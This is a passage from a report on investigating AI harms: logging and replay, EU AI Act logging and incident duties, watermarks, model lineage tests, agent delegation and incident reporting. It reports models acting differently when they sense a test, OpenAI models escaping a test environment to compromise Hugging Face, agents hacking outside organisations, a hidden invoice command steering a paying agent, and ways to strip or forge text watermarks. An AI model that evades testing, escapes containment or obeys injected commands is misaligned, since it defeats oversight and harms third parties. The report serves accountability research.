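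Replay could not show where the behaviour came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks, but testing that would require detailed information about the training. Their reruns also began from an edited summary, not the exact state of the original system. The reruns show how the model tends to behave in very similar circumstances, which is slightly different from showing why it acted as it did in July.

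A model may also behave differently if it detects a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left one OpenAI model out of these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often. They suspect that one of Anthropic's newer models attacked less partly because it was more aware of being tested.

Some of the most useful findings did not require a replay. Whatever was happening inside the model, the exercise could not have reached real people without internet access. UK AISI has since stopped enabling it by default, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm even when a model misbehaves.

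Old logs can also show whether an incident was unusual. After four incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet during tests, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for signs of internet access. Its model Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged, and found the four known incidents again but no others as serious.

### The EU's logging rules

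The European Union's AI Act will require some logging for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Four of the Act's provisions matter most here.

| Provision | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime | Sets minimum content only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd |
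| Article 19 | Providers must keep the logs for at least six months | Covers only logs under their control |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers, the organisations using the system, must do the same | Covers only logs under their control |
| Article 21 | Providers must give the authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request | Covers only logs under their control |

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2028 as the date for the other main group, AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Du and Chen wrongly describe the logging duty as already in force.

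Some related duties did start on time. Since August 2026, Article 86 has given people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on most kinds of Annex III system to make a decision that seriously affects them. Article 73 also requires providers to investigate serious incidents. Mahale points out that for 16 months, someone refused a loan can demand to know what part the AI system played, even though the AI Act doesn't require anyone to have kept the log that would show it.

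The content of the logs is a bigger problem than the delay. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires a record of when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, it requires a record of events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after sale, and letting deployers monitor its operation. A lender's agent could meet these requirements without recording which document or tool call led it to reject an applicant. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise find no required fields for tool calls, changes to memory, or work that one agent delegates to another.

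A technical standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, might fill this gap. European standards bodies are drafting it, and their public consultation closed on 20 August 2026. Mahale could not read the draft, because such drafts are not public. In its request for the standard, the Commission asked only for specifications that cover everything in Article 12, which is not encouraging because the law leaves the details to the standard.

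The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, 20 times as long. If a fraudster planted a false account number in March and the company discovered the theft in October, the log showing how the number got there could already be gone. Mahale would keep logs and documentation for the same period. It would cost less to keep ordinary logs for a year or two and stop deleting them as soon as anyone reports harm.

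Logs are hardest to assemble when several companies run parts of the same agent. Each company may keep logs only for its own part, and the words "under their control" mean that none has to keep the complete record. Either one company should be responsible for the complete record, or all of them should label their logs with a shared identifier so that investigators can combine them.

### Privacy, cost and systems that cannot be rerun

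The strongest objection to detailed logs is that they contain people's private information. An agent that reads someone's email will copy private messages into its log, including messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that incident-reporting systems could leak data or become targets for attackers.

This is a good reason to restrict who can read logs, but a weaker reason not to keep them. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving full ones only to investigators who need them. They would also keep logs longer when an agent does something risky, such as handling money, than when it plans a holiday. In 2025 Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under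 which they stored nothing unless the law required it. These agreements protect privacy very well, but a customer whose agent can move money or control machinery should have to keep its own logs instead.

A company can also store a hash, a short code computed from a document, in the main log and keep the document itself in a more secure place. Anyone with the document can later check it against the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it. The hash doesn't help if the company has deleted the document, because nobody can reconstruct the contents from it.

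Some items take far more resources to record than others. Versions, permissions, approvals and times take very little. Mahale considers the random seeds the most urgent item, because recording them properly takes no extra resources if developers plan for it, and nobody can add them later. The most demanding item on Mahale's list is the probability that the model gave to every option for each piece of text. Suppose a model chooses each piece from 100,000 options and a task takes 10,000 such choices. At two bytes per option, the probabilities would fill 2 gigabytes, while the text itself would fill about 40 kilobytes. Without these probabilities, estimates of some effects are less precise but still possible, so most companies could reasonably leave the probabilities out.

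The technical objection is that many AI systems can't be rerun exactly, even with the right seed. Mahale cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a model the same request 1,000 times with its random choices switched off. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). The answers differed because servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly alters the arithmetic. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 answers were the same. But few companies control the servers their agents run on, and a new chip or software version can change the answers again.

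Inexact replay can still be informative if investigators repeat it often enough. They should first rerun the events unchanged to see how much the results vary. Suppose the agent pays the fake invoice in 70 of 100 unchanged reruns, and in 10 of 100 when investigators remove the hidden command. The command then accounts for 60 of the 70 payments, so there is about an 86 percent chance that it caused the real one. Courts apply the same reasoning to cancer statistics. It assumes that the reruns resemble the original events and that the command never made a payment less likely. If the figures were 70 and 68, the difference could easily be due to chance.

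Investigators must not repeat some steps, because rerunning the agent with its real tools could send another $400,000 to the fraudster. Mahale proposes that developers label in advance the tools that are unsafe to rerun. A simulator can then return the recorded response, as long as the agent makes the same request. If the agent makes a different request, the simulator has to invent a response, and the reliability of the result depends on how closely that response matches what the real tool would have returned.

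Rerunning an agent also requires the model it used. AI companies replace their models often, and an old version may be unavailable by the time a case reaches court. A developer that withdraws a model should keep a working copy for at least as long as anyone has to keep the logs.

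## Tracing outputs, models and agents to their source

An operator's logs are useful only if investigators know which operator to ask. Suppose a leaflet recommending a poisonous dose of a common painkiller spreads online, and several people die after following it. A chatbot seems to have written it, but nobody knows which one or who asked for it. Dozens of companies could have the conversation in their logs, but none has a reason to search for it.

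Investigators might have to trace the leaflet to the AI system that wrote it. If that system ran on an altered copy of a model, they would also want to know whose model it was. If an AI agent posted the leaflet, they would want to know who the agent was working for.

### Signed credentials on files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body, publishes a widely used system for recording where images, video and other files came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its main parts, which work together like this:

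1. A camera or AI system writes a manifest, a set of statements about the file's origin, any edits and any use of AI.
2. It adds a hash of the file, which ties the statements to that file and no other.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate from an approved authority shows whose key it is.
4. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash, check the signature and see whether the authority is on C2PA's trust list.

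According to C2PA (2025), any organisation that issues certificates and meets the coalition's requirements can join that list.

A screenshot or an upload to most websites removes a file's credentials. Credentials can also be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a valid signature shows which key signed the manifest and that nobody has changed the manifest since, but not that its statements are true.

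In September 2025, a photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken, without breaking the cryptography. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that he copied a file from another camera onto the memory card, then used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black image, and the camera signed the result.

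Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that cameras could go on signing if their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's service, and that online checking tools still accepted the signatures. The standard allowed this because, as *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) found, approved checking tools don't have to look for revoked certificates. A thief could therefore keep using a stolen key after its owner had reported the theft. The paper also found that forgers can replace a file's timestamp without detection. An investigator should check for revocation separately and look for other evidence of the date.

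### Watermarks in text

Text that someone pastes into a message has no metadata, so AI companies put a statistical pattern in the words themselves. A simple version works as follows:

1. Before choosing each word, the model uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide its vocabulary at random into two halves.
2. When several words would do, it slightly favours those in one half.
3. A detector with the same key recreates the halves and counts how many of the words came from the favoured ones.

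In a 200-word text without a watermark, about 100 words would come from the favoured halves by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. A count of 130 is (130 − 100) ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2, standard deviations above that. Chance would produce a count that high in about one in 75,000 texts. In a 20-word text, the same proportion is 13 words, and chance would produce 13 or more about 13 percent of the time. These figures assume that each word is an independent coin toss, so the detector can give a misleading result for a text that repeats itself.

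Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a subtler method, based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. The key replaces the random numbers that would otherwise settle close choices between words, so no word becomes more common overall. Neither method leaves much of a mark where there is little choice of words. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested SynthID-Text and found that at least a quarter of the code samples came out identical with and without the watermark. The detector, set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts by mistake, found 39 percent of marked texts at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent at 400.

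Paraphrasing makes detection much harder.

- *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) had another AI model reword marked texts. The detector then found 35 percent of those from one model and 57 percent of those from another.
- In *OpenMarkX* (2025), detectors found 25 to 32 percent of marked texts after one paraphrase and 12 to 17 percent after three.
- *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) had the worst results. Its detector found the SynthID mark in only 20 percent of marked texts, and paraphrasing then erased 58 of the 59 marks it had found. It also flagged 5.4 percent of unmarked texts.

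The studies used different watermarks and settings, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But they all found that someone who wants to remove a text watermark usually can.

A missing mark is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't write the text. At the rates for 200 tokens, finding a mark is 39 times as likely if the model wrote the text as if it didn't, and finding no mark is 0.62 times as likely. Text without a mark might also come from an older model or one that another company runs.

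A genuine mark can mislead too. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that people may have used Claude only to translate or summarise somebody else's work. If the leaflet's author chose the dose and asked Claude for a translation, the detector would correctly find Claude's mark on advice that came from a person.

Someone could also alter the dose afterwards, which *DualGuard* (2025) calls a piggyback spoofing attack. In the simple version, changing "two tablets" to "twenty tablets" affects the count for at most two words, so the count would fall from 130 to no lower than 128, still almost 4 standard deviations above expectation. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, found that marks that survive editing are open to this kind of forgery and that unforgeable marks are easy to remove.

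Investigators also need to know which company's detector to use, because each has its own key. If they tried 50 detectors, each with an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging a text, the chance that at least one would flag a leaflet written entirely by a person would be about 40 percent. They should set a stricter threshold when they use many detectors.

### Identifying a model and its parents

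A developer can publish a hash of each model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A suspect file with the same hash is an exact copy. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a copy no longer matches once someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on a small amount of data) or compresses it. Many developers let anyone download their weights, and people can then make these changes or run the model with software that doesn't watermark its output.

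To recognise an altered copy of a model, investigators need to test whether it derives from the original. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) does this by comparing the models' weights. On the paper's benchmarks, the test perfectly separated fine-tuned and compressed descendants from independent models, and it also separated them from models that had only learned to imitate the original's answers. But investigators need the suspect model's weights, which an offender is unlikely to hand over.

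Investigators who can only send a model questions can compare its pattern of answers, called a fingerprint, with those of known models. *Witness Overlap* (2026) applied such a method to 176 models. The method recognised 146 of 160 parent-and-descendant pairs (91 percent) and wrongly matched 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs. *Stemma* (2026) cautions that fingerprints can shift when someone changes a model's instructions or trains it further.

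How far to trust a match depends on how many models the investigators compared. If they have a shortlist of ten possible parents that includes the real one, a match at these error rates has more than a 99 percent chance of being right. If they instead compare the suspect with every model on a large website, where one is the parent and 240,000 are unrelated, they should expect about 100 false matches and at most one true one. Any particular match then has less than a 1 percent chance of being right. This is an example of the base-rate problem, in which even a very accurate test produces mostly false matches because nearly all the candidates are unrelated. The false-match rate is also uncertain, because it is based on a single false match.

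Some newer methods control false matches more carefully. Language models retain faint traces of the order of their training examples, and later examples leave stronger traces. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses these traces to test whether a suspect model reflects the order in which a particular developer trained its own model. An unrelated model would match only by chance, so the developer can calculate how often the test will produce a false match. The test requires the developer to have kept a record of the training order.

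*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a set of possible parent models instead of a single one. When 2 of 50 candidates were true relatives, the set included both 96 percent of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. A court would learn more from such a set than from one confidently named model, because it would show which other models might be responsible.

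A model's ancestry can affect who is responsible for the harm it causes. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that a model can pass its vulnerabilities to models fine-tuned from it, but not the other way round. If the painkiller leaflet came from a descendant of a model with a known flaw, investigators could ask whether the original developer should have fixed the flaw. But thousands of people may have downloaded the original model, and a lineage test can't show which of them altered it or wrote the leaflet.

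### Identifying an agent's user

An agent often logs in to websites as its user, so the website can't tell which of them is acting. This is much the same problem as at the dam whose six operators share a password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls logging in as the user impersonation and proposes delegation instead, in which the agent uses a credential that names both the user and the agent.

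Suppose Clara wants an agent to buy her a plane ticket.

1. The company that runs the agent gives it an identifier and a signing key of its own.
2. Clara signs a delegation that lets this agent spend up to $500 on flights until Friday.
3. The agent sends the airline the delegation with a signed order.
4. The airline checks the signatures, the spending limit and the expiry date. It also checks that Clara hasn't cancelled the delegation, then keeps a copy.

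According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), the airline should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that it has permission. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), the agent's owner issues the credential and can revoke it early if the agent misbehaves. But Clara's signature is of little use to investigators unless someone has checked who Clara is. The work could be divided as follows.

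| Record | Who could issue it | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identifier | The company running the agent | Websites and other agents |
| Delegation | The user | The website, before it acts on a request |
| Link between the user's key and a real person | A bank, employer or government identity service | Investigators, with a court order |

Some tools for tracing AI agents to their source already exist for shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that records a user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the transaction, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants authenticate agents.

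A delegation shows what Clara allowed, but not everything she intended. A thief could use her key, or a hidden command on a web page could make her agent buy the wrong ticket while staying within her limit. Criminals can also run agents without identifiers. Websites could refuse to let these agents move money or rent servers, but there will always be forums where they can post a leaflet.

### Tracing engineered DNA to a laboratory

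Biologists have tried to trace designs that carry no deliberate mark. Genetic engineers can achieve the same result in many ways, and their choices depend partly on training and habit. A computer can learn which combinations are typical of each laboratory.

Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on the sequences of 42,364 plasmids, small loops of DNA that researchers at 2,230 laboratories had deposited in a public collection. The network's first guess was the right laboratory 48 percent of the time, and its top ten guesses included the right one 70 percent of the time. A single random guess would be right less than 0.1 percent of the time. The network often had to identify a laboratory from a combination of choices that were each common, because no single choice was distinctive enough.

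Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021) raised those figures to 76 and 85 percent in *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*. Their program also identifies the stretches of DNA that produced each match, so an expert for the accused laboratory can examine them and perhaps show that many other laboratories use them too.

Even so, the program's first choice is wrong about a quarter of the time, and the program can name only laboratories that it has examples from. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* notes that unpublished work and work by companies, governments and amateurs are harder to trace. If one of them made a dangerous sequence, the program might name an innocent university laboratory with a similar style. Someone could also deliberately copy a laboratory's style. The method can't trace a natural virus that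 escaped from a laboratory, because nobody designed it.

Attribution of this kind is therefore better for deciding which laboratories to visit first than for proving who was responsible. The investigation of the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 took almost a decade and cost $100 million. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* reports that the National Academy of Sciences still found that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish the anthrax's origins.

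### Legal duties to mark AI content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a form that computers can detect. Unlike the Act's logging rules, this duty already applies.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New systems must mark their output, and systems that interact with people must disclose that they are AI |
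| 2 December 2026 | Systems already on the market before August must mark their output too |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the EU's code of practice must make their watermark detectors work together |

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for not marking its output. Open-source systems are not exempt. CREATe reports that a very similar Californian law also came into force on 2 August, and that a developer soon released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark.

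The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) gives the threshold as 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words; a leaflet could easily be shorter. Companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts, including police, journalists and researchers, because the results can mislead.

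Even if everyone complied, investigators could trace the leaflet only as far as a company. The code makes keeping copies of outputs optional and creates no general duty to keep users' prompts. The company might be able to confirm that its system probably wrote the leaflet but not know who asked for it.

In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) said companies must design AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. The guidelines don't require anyone to check that the second disclosure is true.

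### Anonymity and surveillance

If governments required every AI output to identify its user, tracing would be much easier, but the rule would also expose a nurse who used a chatbot to polish an anonymous complaint about her hospital, or a dissident who used one to translate a pamphlet. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing about the user, and under the code, companies that do keep outputs are to respect the protection of journalists' sources. These limits are sensible, although they mean that some people who write dangerous leaflets will never be found.

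Agents can also disclose too much about their users. A man whose agent asks a clinic about HIV tests may not want to give his name before he has decided to book one. The agent could instead give a pseudonym, while an identity service holds his real name and releases it only under a court order. He would then have to trust the service not to leak his name and the courts not to order its release too readily.

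The case for checking identity is strongest when an agent can do serious damage, for example by moving large sums, ordering synthetic DNA or controlling machinery. It is much weaker for ordinary writing. Anyone determined to hide can write with a downloaded model on their own computer, so a rule requiring names on all AI text would mostly identify people who had done nothing wrong.

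## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

Logs and identifiers are useful only after somebody notices harm and reports it to a body that can investigate. Suppose an ambulance service in Ghent, Belgium, uses an AI system to rank emergency calls. A company in Dublin began selling the system in 2028, and the system runs on another company's general-purpose model. On 1 March 2029, a man calls with chest pains. The system ranks his call as non-urgent, and he dies before an ambulance arrives 50 minutes later.

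The model may have misunderstood the caller's dialect, an update may have introduced a fault, or the operator may have typed in the wrong symptoms. Perhaps every ambulance was busy and ranking the call higher wouldn't have helped. Under the EU's AI Act, systems that rank emergency calls are high-risk, so several organisations would have to act before anyone knew which explanation was true.

| When | Who acts | What they must do | Evidence by then |
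|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Ambulance service | Tell the Dublin company and the Belgian authority as soon as it notices the low ranking | Call recording, ranking, arrival time |
| By 15 March | Dublin company | Report the death to the Belgian authority, even if the report is incomplete | Software version, and a reason to suspect the ranking |
| Straight after reporting | Dublin company | Investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem | Logs, and reruns of the call |
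| Within 7 days of the report | Belgian authority | Take appropriate measures, which can include a recall | The company's report and its answers to questions |
| By 18 March | Model's developer, if it heard on 8 March | Report to the EU's AI Office | Whatever shows the model's involvement |
| Every four weeks until the matter is resolved | Model's developer | Send updates | New findings |
| Within 60 days of resolution | Model's developer | Send a final report | Analysis of the root cause, with the model's inputs and outputs |

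The last three duties apply only if the developer follows the EU's code of practice and the EU classes the model as posing systemic risk, a category for the most capable models.

The Dublin company's ten days start when either it or the ambulance service becomes aware of the incident. If the service waited until 13 March to tell the company, the company would have only two days left.

If the Dublin company had also built the model, it would report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of the Belgian authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) would then require the AI Office to pass the information to the authority in Ireland, the company's home country, even though the man died in Belgium.

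Article 73, the AI Act's provision on serious incidents, doesn't require a published finding, so the table doesn't end with one. The authorities may learn exactly what went wrong without telling the man's family or the other cities that use the system.

### Comparing the reporting rules

The EU has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Act's underlying duty to report is binding. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the EU's definitions with those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

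| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Causal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure or widespread breaches, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | A causal link or its reasonable likelihood. For a death, suspicion is enough |
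| EU code, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same kinds of harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Reasonable suspicion is enough for infrastructure and deaths |
| SB 53, frontier models | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if the danger is imminent | The event must have caused the harm. Deception counts without harm if it materially increases catastrophic risk |
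| RAISE, as amended | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The same as SB 53 |

When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that AI developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version covered only incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

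The death in Ghent would probably not be reportable under California's SB 53. Nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The American laws are designed for disasters caused by the most powerful models, while Article 73 also covers ordinary products that harm a single person.

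### Why reports come before proof

Suppose a fault in the ranking system kills somebody in Europe every ten days, and the company needs 100 days to prove the cause. If it didn't have to report the fault until then, about ten more people would die before the authorities heard about it, compared with about one under a ten-day deadline.

A company that had to report only proven causes would have a reason not to look for them, and the evidence could disappear in the meantime. According to act legal, the Commission is concerned that the warning signs of an incident are often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost" by the time a provider learns of it.

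Early reports will often be wrong. If the AI system is at fault in only one reported death in five, the authorities will read four other reports for every one that reveals a fault. That extra work seems reasonable when the fault could kill again, as long as nobody treats a report as proof that the system was at fault. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. According to act legal, the Commission's template for general-purpose models also has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A reader could therefore mistake a company's first guess for its conclusion.

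Article 73 also protects evidence. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system as part of an investigation if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider could argue that this ban doesn't apply to an emergency repair, because the repair isn't part of an investigation. The ban also ends as soon as the provider informs the authorities, who don't have to approve the change.

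The ban could still delay a repair that would protect other callers. This conflict is easier to resolve for software than for a crashed plane, because the company can copy the faulty version, with its settings and data, before repairing the original. In Ghent, staff could rank the calls themselves while the company made the copy.

### Whether Article 73 applies yet

It is doubtful whether the duty to investigate serious incidents applies to anyone yet. Mahale treats it as in force since 2 August 2026, although the logging duty is not. If that is right, a provider may have to find a cause without the records it would need.

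Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, and the July 2026 regulation postponed most of that article to the same dates as the logging duty. For systems that rank emergency calls, the date is December 2027.

The regulation also exempts from the Act any high-risk system that is on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless its design changes significantly after that date. Every high-risk system on sale today qualifies. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

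The opposing argument is that legislators could have postponed Article 73 and didn't. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the provisions they did not postpone began to apply on 2 August. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* entry lists incident reporting as in force since that day for AI in regulated products. A court that wanted to give Article 73 some effect could use the Act's annexes to identify the systems legislators had in mind.

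The case against seems stronger, mainly because of the exemption, which would still apply even if a court found another way to decide which systems are high-risk. The same doubt applies to the right to an explanation that took effect on 2 August. A provider whose system may have killed someone should report the death anyway, but the victim's family can't count on the law to require it.

Providers also appear to lack final guidance on reporting serious incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The final version was expected to apply from August 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*).

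### Incidents during testing

The duty to report incidents involving general-purpose models is more firmly established, because the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). But the duty may not cover models that developers are still testing.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

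By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the cases raise the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November.

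The code of practice applies throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so a developer that hasn't signed it could argue that it doesn't have to report incidents involving a model it has never put on the market. This would be a serious gap, because developers test their most capable models before anyone else can use them.

SB 53 might not have covered the Hugging Face incident either. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, so the law would have required OpenAI to report the incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

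### Near misses and undetected incidents

If the dispatcher in Ghent had overruled the system and the man had survived, the event would have been a near miss. Organisations disagree about whether to count near misses as AI incidents.

Sidhu and colleagues show that the public AI Incident Database includes alleged "near harm" as well as harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and Article 73 both require actual harm. The EU's code calls for data on near misses only if they seem connected with a serious incident that the developer is reporting, so the authorities would hear about them only after a serious incident.

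Ignoring near misses wastes evidence. If dispatchers catch 99 of every 100 dangerous rankings an AI system produces, there are 99 near misses for every harmful ranking that could have revealed the same fault. Sidhu and colleagues note that other dangerous industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

The main objection is the amount of work needed to write and read the reports. The ambulance service could instead send a monthly count of how often dispatchers overruled the system, and a full report only when the ranking could have killed someone. A sudden rise in the count would be a reason to investigate, although dispatchers are sometimes wrong too.

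Counting incidents is also difficult when one fault affects many places. If the same update misranks calls in 300 cities, an authority could record one incident or 300. It should record both the number of faults, which shows how many need repair, and the number of places affected, which shows how much harm the faults could do.

Automatic monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The study concerned faults in running a cloud service, so the proportion could be quite different for injuries. It also covers only detected incidents, and nobody knows how many went undetected.

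People are bad at noticing harm that is spread thinly across many people. Suppose a hiring system accepts 10 percent of applicants from one group and 8 percent of equally qualified applicants from another. No rejected applicant could detect the difference from their own case. To find it, someone has to compare the results for thousands of applicants, and usually only the employer or the system's provider can do that.

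### The OECD framework and public databases

In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria. They cover how the system was used, how autonomous it was, whether several systems interacted and who suffered harm. They also cover whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with more specific categories such as human error, deliberate misuse and overreliance on the system.

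The Commission's simpler template has open-ended questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to the final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that such questions may produce uninformative answers. But detailed categories are also risky when the cause is unknown, because a company that must choose one within ten days may choose "human error" and then defend that choice.

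One of the classification schemes used with the AI Incident Database usefully marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". An initial report could go further and list every explanation the company hasn't ruled out and the evidence that would distinguish between them. For Ghent, that evidence would include the call recording, the operator's notes and the positions of the ambulances.

Dates also need to be defined carefully. The Commission's template includes the date an incident ended, but doesn't specify whether that means when the company repaired the system or when the harm stopped.

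Several public databases record AI incidents without requiring official reports. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for them, while the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from anyone.

Databases that depend on the press can mislead people about how common incidents are. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and the share that journalists cover rises from 5 to 10 percent, the database count doubles from 50 to 100 even though AI is no more dangerous. Journalists also have good reasons to cover a death and ignore a near miss, so the databases are likely to underrepresent minor and undramatic incidents.

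Press reports seldom include logs, settings or software versions. An incident database built from them can therefore show that people have blamed a certain kind of system for a certain kind of harm, but it usually can't show that the system caused it. Investigators can still use the database to find similar cases and ask those involved for their records.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American software company Palantir, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing American officials, that blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon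 had not released its own findings by 26 November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

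The three reported causes could all be true. A human planner can choose the wrong target from outdated intelligence as easily as an AI system can, so proof that the military used AI to choose the target would not show that AI made a difference. Investigators would need to know what the intelligence files recorded about the building, what Maven recommended, and what happened to the warnings.

The quality of a human decision also depends on the time and information available. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 people shared the work around the clock, each target would get about half an hour of one person's attention, or about seven minutes if only five people shared it. Amodei's statement that a human decides could therefore be true whether targets are checked carefully or hardly at all.

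Civilian reporting rules don't help with military incidents. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activities of the federal government. Governments want these exclusions because incident reports could reveal targets, sources and weaknesses to an enemy. Even without the exclusions, requiring developers to report incidents would achieve little if, like Amodei, they didn't know how the military had used their model.

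Secrecy justifies withholding some details, but not the whole explanation. The Pentagon's inspector general and congressional committees can examine secret records, and the Pentagon could publish its findings without the sensitive parts. It could also say whether anyone checked recent images of the building before the strike. That check might have saved the children whether the mistake began with an analyst, an old file or Maven.

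### An independent investigation body

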